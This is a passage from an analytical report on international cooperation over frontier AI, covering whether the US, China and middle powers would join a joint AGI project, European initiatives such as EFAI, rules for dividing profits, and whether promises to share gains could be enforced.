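A strong lead has the opposite effect from the one in Aarne and Petrie's model. A leader with an 88% chance of winning when both states pause should keep to a mutual pause at any value of *C*, and should pause even if its rival races as long as *C* is above 1.4. The pause only postpones a contest the leader still expects to win. A joint project would make the leader give up part of the prize for good, so Aarne and Petrie's condition fits a joint project better. The United States might therefore accept a moratorium more readily than a partnership.

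*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that the prospect of a catastrophe that would hurt every country equally deters none of them, because each would suffer the same harm whether it raced or waited. This is correct if one country's restraint would not change the risk, but Roussel and colleagues assume that it would. Their assumption is more reasonable for the United States than for most countries, because so much frontier development happens there. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two competing firms, also finds that a higher risk of disaster favours slowing down, as does greater patience.

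### What the United States has said and done

American policy statements suggest a preference for leading alone. In November 2025 the government announced the Genesis Mission, a national project to use AI in scientific research. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) listed earlier orders intended to strengthen America's "global AI dominance" and promote exports of complete American AI systems, a policy that treats other countries as customers. An executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register (2026), again mentioned dominance and called for protecting American technology from theft by adversaries.

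Ten days later, the government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company said it would have to disable both models for all customers, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

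The government was evidently willing to cut off allies, and to cost an American company sales, when it saw a risk to national security. Miller (2026), *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that the government reversed the order after the Commerce Department reviewed those concerns. The reversal is therefore not evidence that allied pressure worked. But the episode also supports MacAskill's point about talent, because an American laboratory that employs foreign researchers can't easily shut foreigners out. The order left American customers without the models too.

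The government's next major step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with six American AI and chip companies signed on 29 September. It commits the companies to safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that it has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). The name is weak evidence that American leaders already believe in MacAskill's second scenario, and the president's economic advisers had left AGI out of their forecasts in January.

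Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence includes the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, the safety institutes that followed and an executive order by President Biden. These are weak evidence about the present American government, which began reversing Biden's AI policies in January 2025. In October 2026 Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

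A government that refuses to work with China might still work with allies. It already works with them on supply chains through Pax Silica, though without sharing models or profits.

### What China wants

China publicly supports international AI governance and is the main backer of the new World AI Cooperation Organisation. We would expect this from a country that is behind, since it has more to gain from rules that bind the leader. But the organisation does not require China to share its models or stop its companies from racing. Roussel and colleagues cite the example of Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

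Forethought's plan would let China join later, but China might well refuse to give up its own frontier programmes and to accept an American majority. Non-founding countries and companies could together buy only 23% of the equity.

We can use the assumptions from the American example to estimate what China might demand. Suppose China has the remaining 20% chance of winning a very large prize and faces the same 20% risk of catastrophe in a race. Racing is then worth 16% of the prize to China. Because the joint project succeeds 95% of the time, China would need a share of about 17% to join, or roughly three quarters of the equity open to newcomers. The United States would need about 67%, well above the 52% that Forethought offers it.

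The United States and China would together demand 84%, leaving 16% for all the other members. That 16% is left only because the joint project is safer than a race. If it were as dangerous as a race, the United States would demand 80% and China 20%, leaving nothing for the other members.

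## Why do other countries join, build alone or buy access?

Countries without a leading AI developer can train their own model, share the cost of training one with other countries, pay a foreign company for access or download a free model. Most combine these options. France has its own developer, Mistral, but France also belongs to a new European research laboratory, and many French companies use American models. Whether such countries would commit large sums to a joint project depends on how much they would save, how good the joint model would be and how much they trust foreign suppliers.

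### What countries save by sharing

Members of a joint project would share the fixed cost of training a model, and each would pay to run it for its own use. Suppose that training a model and keeping it up to date costs *F* a year, and that running it costs each country *R*. If *n* countries divide the training bill equally, each pays

*F* / *n* + *R*

The table assumes that training costs $10 billion a year and running the model costs each country $2 billion.

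| Members | Training cost for each | Running cost for each | Total for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| 2 | $5 billion | $2 billion | $7 billion |
| 5 | $2 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| 10 | $1 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion |
| 20 | $0.5 billion | $2 billion | $2.5 billion |

A second member saves the first $5 billion a year, but growing from ten members to twenty saves each only $0.5 billion. Larger groups also tend to decide more slowly. If each extra member costs every other member *m* a year in delays and compromises, the cheapest size for the group is

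*n* = √(*F* / *m*)

With *m* at $0.1 billion, that is ten members. If training becomes four times as expensive, it rises to twenty.

The value of the finished model does not appear in this formula. A more valuable model could favour a smaller group, because members would have more to quarrel about, which would raise *m*. If *m* rose fourfold and training costs stayed the same, the cheapest size would fall from ten members to five. A country that expects to earn more from AI can also better afford to train a model alone. High training costs are therefore a clearer reason to pool than high expected gains.

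Those costs already exceed most national research budgets. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, an analysis by a European think tank, cites an Epoch AI projection that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models.

### Buying access or using a free model

An American company can spread its training costs over customers worldwide. If it served fifty countries of equal size, a $10 billion training bill would come to $0.2 billion for each, compared with $1 billion each in a group of ten. The company could add $0.5 billion of profit to every country's bill and still be cheaper. Countries that only want to save money should therefore buy access, unless sellers face little competition.

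The main drawback of buying access is that the seller's government can end it, as the United States briefly did in June 2026. Free models with published weights carry less of this risk, because anyone with enough chips can run them and nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy. But their developers can stop publishing new versions. Many of these developers are also Chinese, and a government may not want a Chinese model running inside its ministries or power grid.

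### The frontier premium

How much a country loses by relying on free models depends on the gap between the best AI systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil call this gap the "frontier premium". In an October 2026 analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, they argue that middle powers should choose their strategy according to this premium and how fast the frontier is advancing.

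This example shows how the premium changes the value of joining a project. Suppose the best model is worth $100 billion a year to a country, and access to it costs $10 billion. If the seller's government cuts off access, the country stops paying and uses a free model. The country could instead pay $5 billion a year towards a joint model that closes half the gap between the free model and the best one. The table gives the country's expected net benefit in billions of dollars a year.

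| Choice | Small premium (free model worth 95) | Large premium (free model worth 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Use the free model | 95 | 40 |
| Buy access, 20% chance of being cut off | 91 | 80 |
| Buy access, 80% chance of being cut off | 94 | 50 |
| Join the project | 92.5 | 65 |

When the premium is small, the country should use the free model, and the risk of losing access hardly matters. When the premium is large, it should buy if access is fairly secure and join if the chance of being cut off is above 50%.

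If AI becomes ten times as valuable and the price of access also rises tenfold, but the joint project still costs $5 billion, the threshold falls only from 50% to 41%. If the project's cost rises tenfold too, the threshold doesn't change. In this example, a country's trust in its supplier affects the decision far more than the size of the gains does.

The quality of the joint model matters as much. If it closed just a quarter of the gap, the country should join only if the chance of being cut off were above 80%.

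Fast progress makes it harder for a joint project to keep up. If the value of the best model grows by 10% a year, a model that is two years behind is still worth 83% as much. If the value doubles every year, the older model is worth only a quarter as much. Combining speed with the frontier premium gives four situations:

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Free models are nearly as good, so there is little reason to join | The gap is worth closing and a project has time to close it |
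| Fast progress | Free models keep up, so money is better spent on using them | Exclusion costs most, but a project may never catch up |

Winter-Levy and his co-authors call the combination of fast progress and a large premium "Chokepoint World". They think the best option for some middle powers in that world may be a position in the AI supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off. They also warn that speed and the premium are connected, because progress that depends on huge amounts of compute may also widen the leader's advantage. If so, slow progress with a large premium, the combination that would best suit a joint project, may be unlikely.

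### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. It will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027 with initial funding of over €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

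Most of that money appears to be private. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports private commitments of €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year, in addition to public computing time. The other €200 million of the €1 billion could be public money or the estimated value of the computing time.

The figure for computing time is less certain. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI, un laboratoire de recherche* (2026), a summary that AI agents wrote from another French news report, gives it as 100 million GPU-hours a year. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip, so this equals about 11,400 chips running continuously. At a rental price of €2 an hour, it would be worth about €200 million a year.

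If the chips resemble Nvidia's H100 and run at 40% of their top speed, a year's allowance would provide about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. That is roughly seven times the number OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and the laboratory will have to divide it among many experiments.

The largest companies spend far more. Amazon told investors in February 2026 that it expected about $200 billion of capital spending that year, much of it for AI but some for warehouses and satellites. At that rate, Amazon would spend €1 billion about every two days.

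EFAI can't catch up by training ever larger versions of today's models. Le Fil IA reports that it will study new designs instead, including models of the physical world. If one of these needed far less compute, Europe could gain a great deal from a small investment, but most research of this kind fails.

The laboratory will also be open and non-profit, so members will have little profit to divide. Outsiders will be able to use much of what it publishes, so other governments have a reason to let these seven pay. Members can still expect some benefits of their own, such as new companies near the laboratory, experience for their researchers and a say in what it studies. They could argue over the site, as ITER's members did, even though they share the results.

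EFAI appears to have grown out of a plan by France, Germany and the Commission for a "European Frontier AI" laboratory. They announced it in November 2025 and meant to launch it in late March (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*). In February they still hadn't settled its funding, location or leadership (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*). If this is the same project, it will have taken about a year and a half from announcement to opening. That is quick for international science but slow for frontier AI, and the founders had hardly any profits to argue over.

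### Other projects and the reasons governments give

Nineteen EU countries are planning a much larger project to develop AI for industry. *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) reports that over €10 billion is to go into the project and that the governments want a European AI ecosystem of their own. The project uses an EU procedure under which each government normally subsidises companies in its own country. This avoids most arguments over shared profits, but it also means no one builds a single shared model.

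Eighteen EU states are also jointly buying computing time at up to seven planned data centres, which the EU calls AI gigafactories. The four smaller sites would have 25,000 to 75,000 AI chips each and the three larger ones 40,000 to 100,000, according to E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*. Even the smallest would have more than twice the computing capacity reported for EFAI. Public funding could reach €1 billion for each smaller site and €2 billion for each larger one, for a total of up to €10 billion. The official reason is to let Europe develop advanced AI on its own infrastructure and under its own rules, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call to spur over EUR 30 billion*.

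Sharing chips saves less than sharing a finished model, because two countries can use the same model at once but not the same chip. Pooling chips mainly helps with occasional large jobs. If eighteen countries each contribute 1,000 chips, one of them can use all 18,000 to finish a training run in about twenty days, instead of a year on its own 1,000, but the run still uses the same number of chip-hours.

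EuroHPC JU, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, has invited European developers to use them to train a model equivalent to one with at least 400 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Its stated aim is to close a "strategic gap" (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Canadian researchers and start-ups have also gained access to these supercomputers, including Jupiter in Germany. But the European and Canadian machines together still fall far short of the giant American data centres, according to *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* (Loupia, 2026).

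Germany is pursuing several strategies. It belongs to EFAI and formed a Sovereign Technology Alliance with Canada in February 2026. A German research centre and its French counterpart, Inria, have planned a joint AI centre, DW reported. Germany also has its own €125 million programme for new European AI laboratories, which it hopes will reduce reliance on American and Chinese technology, according to TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026). The programme will fund up to ten teams for two years and prepare up to three of them to raise €1 billion from investors, according to *SPRIND Next Frontier AI* (2026). Ten teams would receive an average of €12.5 million each, so private investors would have to provide nearly all the money for a frontier model.

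| Project | Members | What they share | Main reason governments give |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Future AI Initiative | 7 states and the Commission | Computing time and research | Less dependence on the United States and China |
| Industrial AI project | 19 EU states | A coordinated programme of subsidies | Growth of a European AI industry |
| Joint purchase of computing time | 18 EU states | Time at large data centres | Control over infrastructure |
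| Canada–Germany alliance | 2 states | Research and technology | Less dependence on foreign suppliers |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories by September 2026 | Plans for chip supply chains | Economic security |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | 29 states agreed to found it | Talks on AI policy | Cooperation and global governance |

None of these projects would give its members shares in a jointly owned frontier model. They also do not require a country to give up its own AI programme, as Forethought's plan would. Members keep nearly all their alternatives, so their willingness to join is only weak evidence that they would accept a more demanding agreement.

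### Should middle powers build together or bargain?

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, thinks Europe should bargain with American AI companies. According to his critic Caffarra (2026) in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Leicht argues that Europe has industrial data and expertise but no frontier models, while American companies have the models but struggle to build enough data centres at home. In this account, European governments should welcome the companies' data centres and encourage manufacturers to form joint ventures with American laboratories. Each side would then need the other too much to break the deal.

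Caffarra, a competition economist, replies that such a deal would deepen Europe's dependence. She argues that Europe has already lost control of cloud computing to American companies and would lose control of its factories too. She wants Europe to build its own computing infrastructure and models.

Her objection resembles what economists call a hold-up problem. Suppose a carmaker designs a production line around an American AI model that costs $40 million a year. The contract comes up for renewal three years before the line closes. A rival model costs the same, but switching to it would cost another $90 million, or $30 million for each remaining year. The American supplier can therefore raise its price by up to $30 million a year before the carmaker would do better to switch.

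Leicht could answer that the supplier would also suffer if the carmaker left, because it had adapted its model to that factory. But the factory's data give the carmaker little leverage if the supplier can keep a copy and sell the resulting improvements to other carmakers. A data centre gives Europe more lasting leverage because its owner can't easily move it, but the data centre is of limited use to Europe if the owner withholds the latest model.

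A more serious problem for Leicht's strategy is that a deal between companies does not bind the American government. In June 2026, Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep its foreign customers, but it had to obey the government's order to cut them off. Joint ventures might make American companies lobby harder against another such order, but the lobbying could still fail.

Caffarra's strategy is expensive, and European companies could fall behind while they waited for European models. She doubts that these companies need frontier models as much as Leicht believes, and suggests that the evidence against smaller, specialised models comes from the frontier laboratories' own announcements. If she is right, industry gains little from using frontier models instead of less advanced ones. European models would then be good enough for factories, but losing access to American models would also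 do less harm.

If Leicht is right about the value of frontier models, relying on weaker European ones could badly hurt manufacturers. But Washington would also have the most reason to control models that valuable. The dispute therefore depends largely on how much more valuable frontier models are than free ones for industrial work, which governments could measure by comparing the two on real factory tasks.

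Winter-Levy and his co-authors advise countries to gain leverage in the AI supply chain. This would help in most of their scenarios, whether a country later joined a project or bought access, but few countries can do it quickly. Taiwan, one of their examples, invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, decades before its chips became indispensable to AI. Finland and Poland have nothing comparable to ASML in the Netherlands, so they have more to gain than the Dutch from pooling resources.

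### Do governments join for the gains or from fear of exclusion?

European leaders gave both reasons at the Paris conference where they launched EFAI. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, so Europe should invest "where the risks of dependency are the greatest" (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*). President Macron said Europeans had "no other choice" but to accelerate.

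The French presidency also forecast that projects by eight large companies, including Airbus, BMW and Mistral, could add up to €150 billion a year to European GDP by 2030–2035. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators Summit* (2026) gives the same figure, which is less than 1% of the EU's output and about a sixth of what Europe would gain from AI in the IMF paper's high scenario. The forecast covers the companies' plans in areas such as chips, aircraft and car design, and doesn't measure what governments expect from EFAI.

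Public statements are imperfect evidence of motive, since warning about dependence is a good way to win support for subsidies. But EFAI's design also suggests that profit is not the main aim. Governments seeking a large return would want shares in the laboratory and keep its discoveries secret. Open research makes more sense for countries that fear exclusion, because a foreign government can't take published results away from them.

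France, Germany and the Commission announced their laboratory seven months before the United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models, so the cutoff can't have caused the original plan. The cutoff may have helped to attract more members afterwards. But AI also became more capable during 2026, which could have raised hopes of economic gain over the same months.

The small budgets count against both explanations. EFAI's private funding and computing time together come to about €360 million a year. In the IMF paper's high scenario, AI is worth about $1 trillion a year to Europe. If governments saw even a 1% chance each year of losing that and thought EFAI could prevent it, they should be willing to pay up to $10 billion a year. Their caution suggests they either doubt the size of the gains, the danger of exclusion or EFAI's ability to help, or hope others will pay.

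Fear of exclusion still explains the current joint projects better than expected gains do. European countries can get most of the growth from AI by using foreign models if access is secure and affordable. The governments that are pooling resources mostly say they doubt it will be. Expected gains matter because they determine how much a country would lose if it were cut off. If the United States could credibly guarantee access, support for joint projects would probably fall even if forecasts of AI's value rose.

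## How could uneven gains be divided, and would promises to share be kept?

A leading country can attract partners by offering something they would not get by staying out, such as money, chips, a vote or secure access to its models. Most such offers require the leader to keep sharing after it no longer needs its partners' help. Partners therefore have to judge both how large their share would be and how likely they are to receive it.

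### Money, access or chips

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes three things a country could share: the resources used to build AI, access to finished models, and the money those models earn. Some supporters of sharing want poorer countries to grow faster, and others want those countries to control their own technology. Leading states may simply want allies, customers or support for safety rules.

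Money is the most flexible way to share gains, because a government can spend it on clinics as well as on AI. Access to an AI model is cheaper to give, since the provider has already trained the model and only has to run it for more people. But only 37% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, which means many could not use the model. The provider can also end access at any time.

Chips give a country more independence if it also has the engineers and data to use them. They are also what a leading state is least willing to give away, because the recipient could become a competitor. Dennis and colleagues cite race models in which a trailing state decides to race because shared technology has brought it close enough to the leader.

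*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. A cash payment or monitored access to an older model makes the recipient better off without much changing which country is stronger, while a copy of the best model's weights or a veto over its use changes the balance of power. The two overlap, because a very large payment that nobody can take back also gives the recipient power.

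Justen thinks benefits could persuade countries to adopt safety rules but might not persuade China to give up its frontier programme. China could fear that the United States would keep the technology and stop paying. Payments for restraint may also lead a country to speed up its AI programme so that it is paid more for stopping it.

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) warn in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that sharing can deepen poorer countries' dependence on the United States or China. They point to global health, where countries that supply genetic material for research usually don't receive the promised benefits. A government that shares this worry may value cheap access to AI at much less than its market price. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India, with its huge market, could demand the means to build AI as well as permission to use it.

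### Four rules for dividing the profits

Suppose a joint project makes a profit of $1 trillion a year. The table shows what four countries would receive if the project divided all of it by a single rule. The investment row is based on the stakes in Forethought's plan and the assumptions that the eight smaller founders invest equally and that India and Kenya invest nothing. National output is a proxy for use.

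| Rule | United States | Netherlands | India | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By investment | $520 billion | $19 billion | $0 | $0 |
| By use | $250 billion | $11 billion | $35 billion | $1 billion |
| Equal share per country | $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| By population | $42 billion | $2 billion | $178 billion | $7 billion |

Dividing profits by population would treat people equally, but it would give the United States 4% of the profit, far less than it could expect to make alone. Equal shares per country would appeal to the United States even less, and would give a Pacific island state as much as India. A project could divide all its profits by either rule only if it didn't need the countries that have the chips.

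Dividing the gains by how much each country uses the system, as Intelsat eventually did, reduces quarrels over prices. But it gives most of the gains to countries that have already adopted AI.

Dividing the gains according to how much each country invests is most likely to satisfy the countries that matter most to the project, because those with the most to invest usually have the best alternatives to joining. It works less well for the Netherlands, whose main contribution would be ASML's machines. The members could count a guaranteed supply of machines as an investment, but they would have to agree on what the guarantee was worth.

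A project can also combine rules, paying investors in proportion to what they put in and reserving a share of the gains for everyone else. Dennis and colleagues leave open whether that share should be divided among countries equally or by population, and whether the poorest should receive more or be paid sooner.

### Forethought's equity plan

Forethought's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" combines several of these rules:

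| Owner | Share of equity | Profit of $1 trillion a year | Profit of $100 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | $520 billion | $52 trillion |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | $150 billion | $15 trillion |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | $100 billion | $10 trillion |
| Later buyers | 23% | $230 billion | $23 trillion |

A country is in good standing if it has not attacked members or trained a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's permission. These countries split half of the 10% equally and the other half by population. With 195 countries and 8.2 billion people, a profit of $1 trillion would give each country about $256 million plus about $6 per person. Kenya would receive $0.6 billion and India $9 billion. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would receive several times its present national output. The American share would be about $1,500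 per American.

If profits were a hundred times as large, each country would receive $25.6 billion plus about $610 per person. Kenya would receive $60 billion, nearly half its current annual output. The Netherlands, with an eighth of the smaller founders' stake, would receive $1.9 trillion, more than its current annual output. The United States would receive more than $150,000 per person.

Kenya should accept at either level of profit, because it has no frontier programme to give up. The larger sum would help it far more but wouldn't change its decision.

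India's choice is harder. Suppose its own frontier programme would cost $20 billion a year and would either capture the whole profit or earn nothing. If the profit is $1 trillion, India should turn down the offer only if its chance of success is above 2.9%. If the profit is $100 trillion, that threshold falls to 0.94% at the same programme cost. The larger profit makes the offer less attractive because the programme's cost is tiny by comparison. This effect would weaken or reverse if training costs rose with the profit, or if India valued extra wealth less as it grew richer.

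China would be offered about $9 billion a year at the lower profit, unless it also bought shares. That is less than 1% of the profit, far below the 17% it would demand in the earlier estimate.

The founders would have to weigh the cost of giving countries in good standing 10% of the profit for free. The investors would presumably cover the project's whole cost, so the United States would pay 58% of the cost for 52% of the profit.

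Countries considering joining should also check how the votes would be divided. Equity held by companies carries no votes, so if companies bought the entire 23%, the United States would hold at least 67.5% of the votes, just over the two thirds needed for major decisions. In Forethought's summary, two thirds of the founding members must also agree, but its draft treaty omits this safeguard. Under the draft, the United States might be able to decide alone when to deploy a model and which countries were in good standing, which determines which countries are paid.

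### Buying shares without a joint project

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Nick Bostrom proposes that foreigners buy shares in the companies that develop AGI, which governments would regulate. In one version, investors from any single country could own up to perhaps 20% of a company. Some shares would carry many more votes than others, and the company could reserve the shares with more votes for citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI.

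Under this model, governments don't have to agree on how to divide the profits, because each investor decides how much to buy. Private money could also cover most of the cost. Bostrom argues that the result would be fairer than a project owned by the US government. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 if one person owns everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. The difference is modest, and the estimate for share ownership assumes that AI shares would be distributed around the world in the same way as other shares.

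Price is a bigger difference between this model and a joint project. Suppose a project costs $1 trillion to build and investors expect it to be worth $10 trillion. A founder that pays 2% of the cost spends $20 billion and gets a stake worth $200 billion. Someone who buys the same stake on the stock market pays about $200 billion, and comes out ahead only if AI does better than the market expected. Shares protect a foreign buyer against missing the boom, but a poor country can't afford many of them.

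The host country also taxes the profits first. If an American company makes $100 billion and pays federal tax at 21%, a foreign fund with 5% of the shares has a claim on $3.95 billion instead of $5 billion. Bostrom accepts that this gives other governments a reason to prefer an intergovernmental project.

Open investment would make some countries less willing to join a multilateral AI project, because they could buy a stake without limiting their own AI programmes. It would not stop rivalry either. Bostrom expects China to continue its programmes even if Chinese investors owned American shares.

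### Promises by companies and governments

AI companies could also promise to donate part of any profit above a very high threshold, as Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2019 with the Windfall Clause. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) describes a related idea, a "Windfall Trust" for everyone alive.

Suppose a company promises to share 20% of any profits above a threshold of 1% of world output, which is about $1.2 trillion. It would owe nothing on profits of $1 trillion and $160 billion on profits of $2 trillion, or about $20 for each person in the world. Such a promise is easy to make when profits are far below the threshold. By the time the company owes anything, its shareholders have a great deal to gain from getting out of the promise, so Dennis and colleagues recommend making it legally binding from the start.

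The record of keeping promises to share is poor so far. OpenAI originally capped investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to a non-profit, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. *Against racing to AGI* notes that OpenAI also promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI and reportedly failed to deliver it. Governments have done little better. The UN asks rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, but only five of 31 exceeded that in 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues. A tenth of the profits from AGI could be much larger than any of these sums.

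### Why a state might break the deal

No court can force a powerful state to honour a treaty as it might force a company to honour a contract. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) shows how this lack of enforcement can prevent a bargain even when both sides want one and neither misunderstands the other. A state that is about to become much stronger can't bind itself not to demand better terms later. The other state may therefore fight now to avoid having to accept those terms, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

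Fearon's example of Finland in 1939 resembles a joint AI project because the concession itself would have made one side stronger. Stalin wanted some small islands to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more. The two countries then fought a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

The Netherlands and Japan would face a similar choice about their chip industries. Their machines and materials would help the United States build AGI, which might then help it design and make chips without either country. They would then have little left to bargain with. Dennis and colleagues add that a country that had planned around promised benefits could end up more vulnerable than if it had been promised nothing.

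Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calculated the most that a rising state can credibly offer. Adapted to an AI project, his formula is

*offer* = *π* + *δ* × (*B* − *M*)

where *π* is this year's profit and *B* is the value, as of next year, of all profits from then on. *M* is what the leading state could secure from next year by breaking the deal. The discount factor, *δ*, is the value today of a dollar paid next year. Partners can believe a promise of this year's profit, because the leading state can hand it over at once. They can't believe a promise that would leave it with less than *M*, because it would do better by breaking it.

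Suppose the project makes $1 trillion every year and *δ* is 0.9, so *B* is $10 trillion. The allies could gain benefits worth $2.5 trillion by keeping their chips and money.

| Part of later profits the United States could secure alone | Most it can credibly offer | Would the allies join? |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $3.7 trillion | Yes |
| 80% | $2.8 trillion | Yes |
| 90% | $1.9 trillion | No |
| 100% | $1 trillion | No |

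Multiplying every sum in this example by ten does not change the answers. A large, rapid shift in power ruins the deal. Larger gains make the problem worse if they come from an intelligence explosion, which would also make the United States far less dependent on its allies.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* warns that a state might attack a rival before the rival completes superintelligent AI. A joint project could reduce that danger only if the potential attacker expected the project's members to keep their promises to it. Justen points out that other states may refuse every deal if they merely believe that the leader could soon break its promises with few consequences.

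### When does a larger prize make cheating more tempting?

Under Forethought's plan, the United States could gain up to 48% of the profit by seizing the whole project. That is up to $480 billion a year if annual profit is $1 trillion, and up to $48 trillion if it is $100 trillion. If its partners could retaliate with trade sanctions costing it $600 billion a year, the threat would deter a seizure in the first case but not in the second.

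A punishment that grows with the profit works better. If the partners could destroy half the project's profit, the United States would be left with 50% if it broke the deal, instead of its agreed 52%. It should then keep the deal whether the profit is $1 trillion or $100 trillion. Any safeguard in the plan can be tested by asking whether it would still cost the United States at least 48% of the profit after AGI had arrived.

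The temptation to seize the partners' share may also level off as the prize grows. If the prize equals what the United States has now, seizing that share would make the country 32% richer than keeping the deal. If the prize is a hundred times as large, the figure is 91%, and it never rises above 92%. A government that cares about proportional gains would therefore be more tempted by a large prize than a small one, but not much more tempted if the prize grew further. It would find the 10% reserved for the rest of the world even easier to give, since keeping it could make the country at most about a fifth richer.

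### Would the proposed safeguards work?

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could reassure other countries about its use of powerful AI, suggests that countries acting together may have stronger safeguards available than one acting alone. Under Forethought's plan, half the project's computing power would be outside the United States. If profits were proportional to computing power, the United States would get 50% of the profit by seizing the half on its own soil, and the deal would barely hold.

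But this assumes that the United States couldn't replace the lost half. Most of the world's AI chips are already there, and Bostrom notes that the government can legally require companies to fill its orders first. In MacAskill's intelligence-explosion scenario, algorithms would double in efficiency about every 22 days, so losing half the machines would set the United States back by only about three weeks.

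Each founder's power to shut down the data centres would be a useful threat, because even a short stoppage would hurt the largest owner most. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year, one lost day would cost the United States $1.4 billion and the Netherlands about $50 million. Higher profits would increase both losses.

If any one country can stop the project, however, a reckless government or a stolen key can stop it too. If each of the eight smaller founders has a 2% chance a year of shutting it down for a bad reason, the chance that at least one does so is 15% a year. Bostrom suggests requiring several countries to act together, such as two thirds of them. That nearly removes the risk of a mistaken shutdown, but it also weakens the threat of a justified one. If each of the eight independently had a 70% chance of defying Washington, the chance that at least six would do so is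 only 55%. The real chance could be lower, because Washington needs to win over only three countries to block a shutdown.

Shutdown switches are useless if the United States can run a copy of the model on other machines or disable the switches first. American engineers would have daily access to half the project's machines, so the partners would need inspectors they trusted there. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a similar weakness in agreements that rely on restrictions built into chips. A state that has secretly found a way round the restrictions can build a lead while the other side is still working out how to remove them from its own chips.

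Split custody is meant to prevent copying. The project would encrypt the model's weights and give each of the nine founders a part, and six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Forethought proposes this only if it is technically feasible. Data centres need the weights in usable form to run the model, so the hardware would have to protect them from its operators. The United States could also train a replacement, since the companies doing the work would probably be American and would know the method. If training took three months, split custody would delay a breach by that long. That might give the partners enough time to respond before AGI, but perhaps not afterwards.

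If the United States paid its partners early, they wouldn't have to trust a later promise, but it can afford to buy them out in advance only if nobody expects very much from AGI. With the discounting used above, the smaller founders' $150 billion a year, starting next year, is worth $1.35 trillion today. If the profit is a hundred times larger, their claim is worth $135 trillion, more than the whole world now produces in a year. Even if they thought there was only a 10% chance of such profits, a fair price would be $13.5 trillion. The United States would also need to pay in stages as chips arrived, since a partner that had received everything could stop deliveries.

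Justen mentions a variant in which states deposit something valuable with a neutral party and lose it if they break the agreement. If the United States deposited $1 trillion, that would equal about two years of the profit it could gain by seizing a project earning $1 trillion a year. If the project were a hundred times as profitable, the same deposit would equal about eight days of that gain.

Interim agreements postpone the hardest questions. Forethought's treaty would be replaced by a permanent one within five years after AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. AGI might have widened the American lead by then, so the partners could be at their weakest during those talks, unlike Intelsat's European members. The partners would be safer if the original shares continued until everyone agreed on new ones, although the United States could break that promise too.

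*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that some opportunities exist only while nobody knows who will hold power after AGI, so it may be better to settle the permanent shares now. But states would still have to keep the agreement once they know who holds power.

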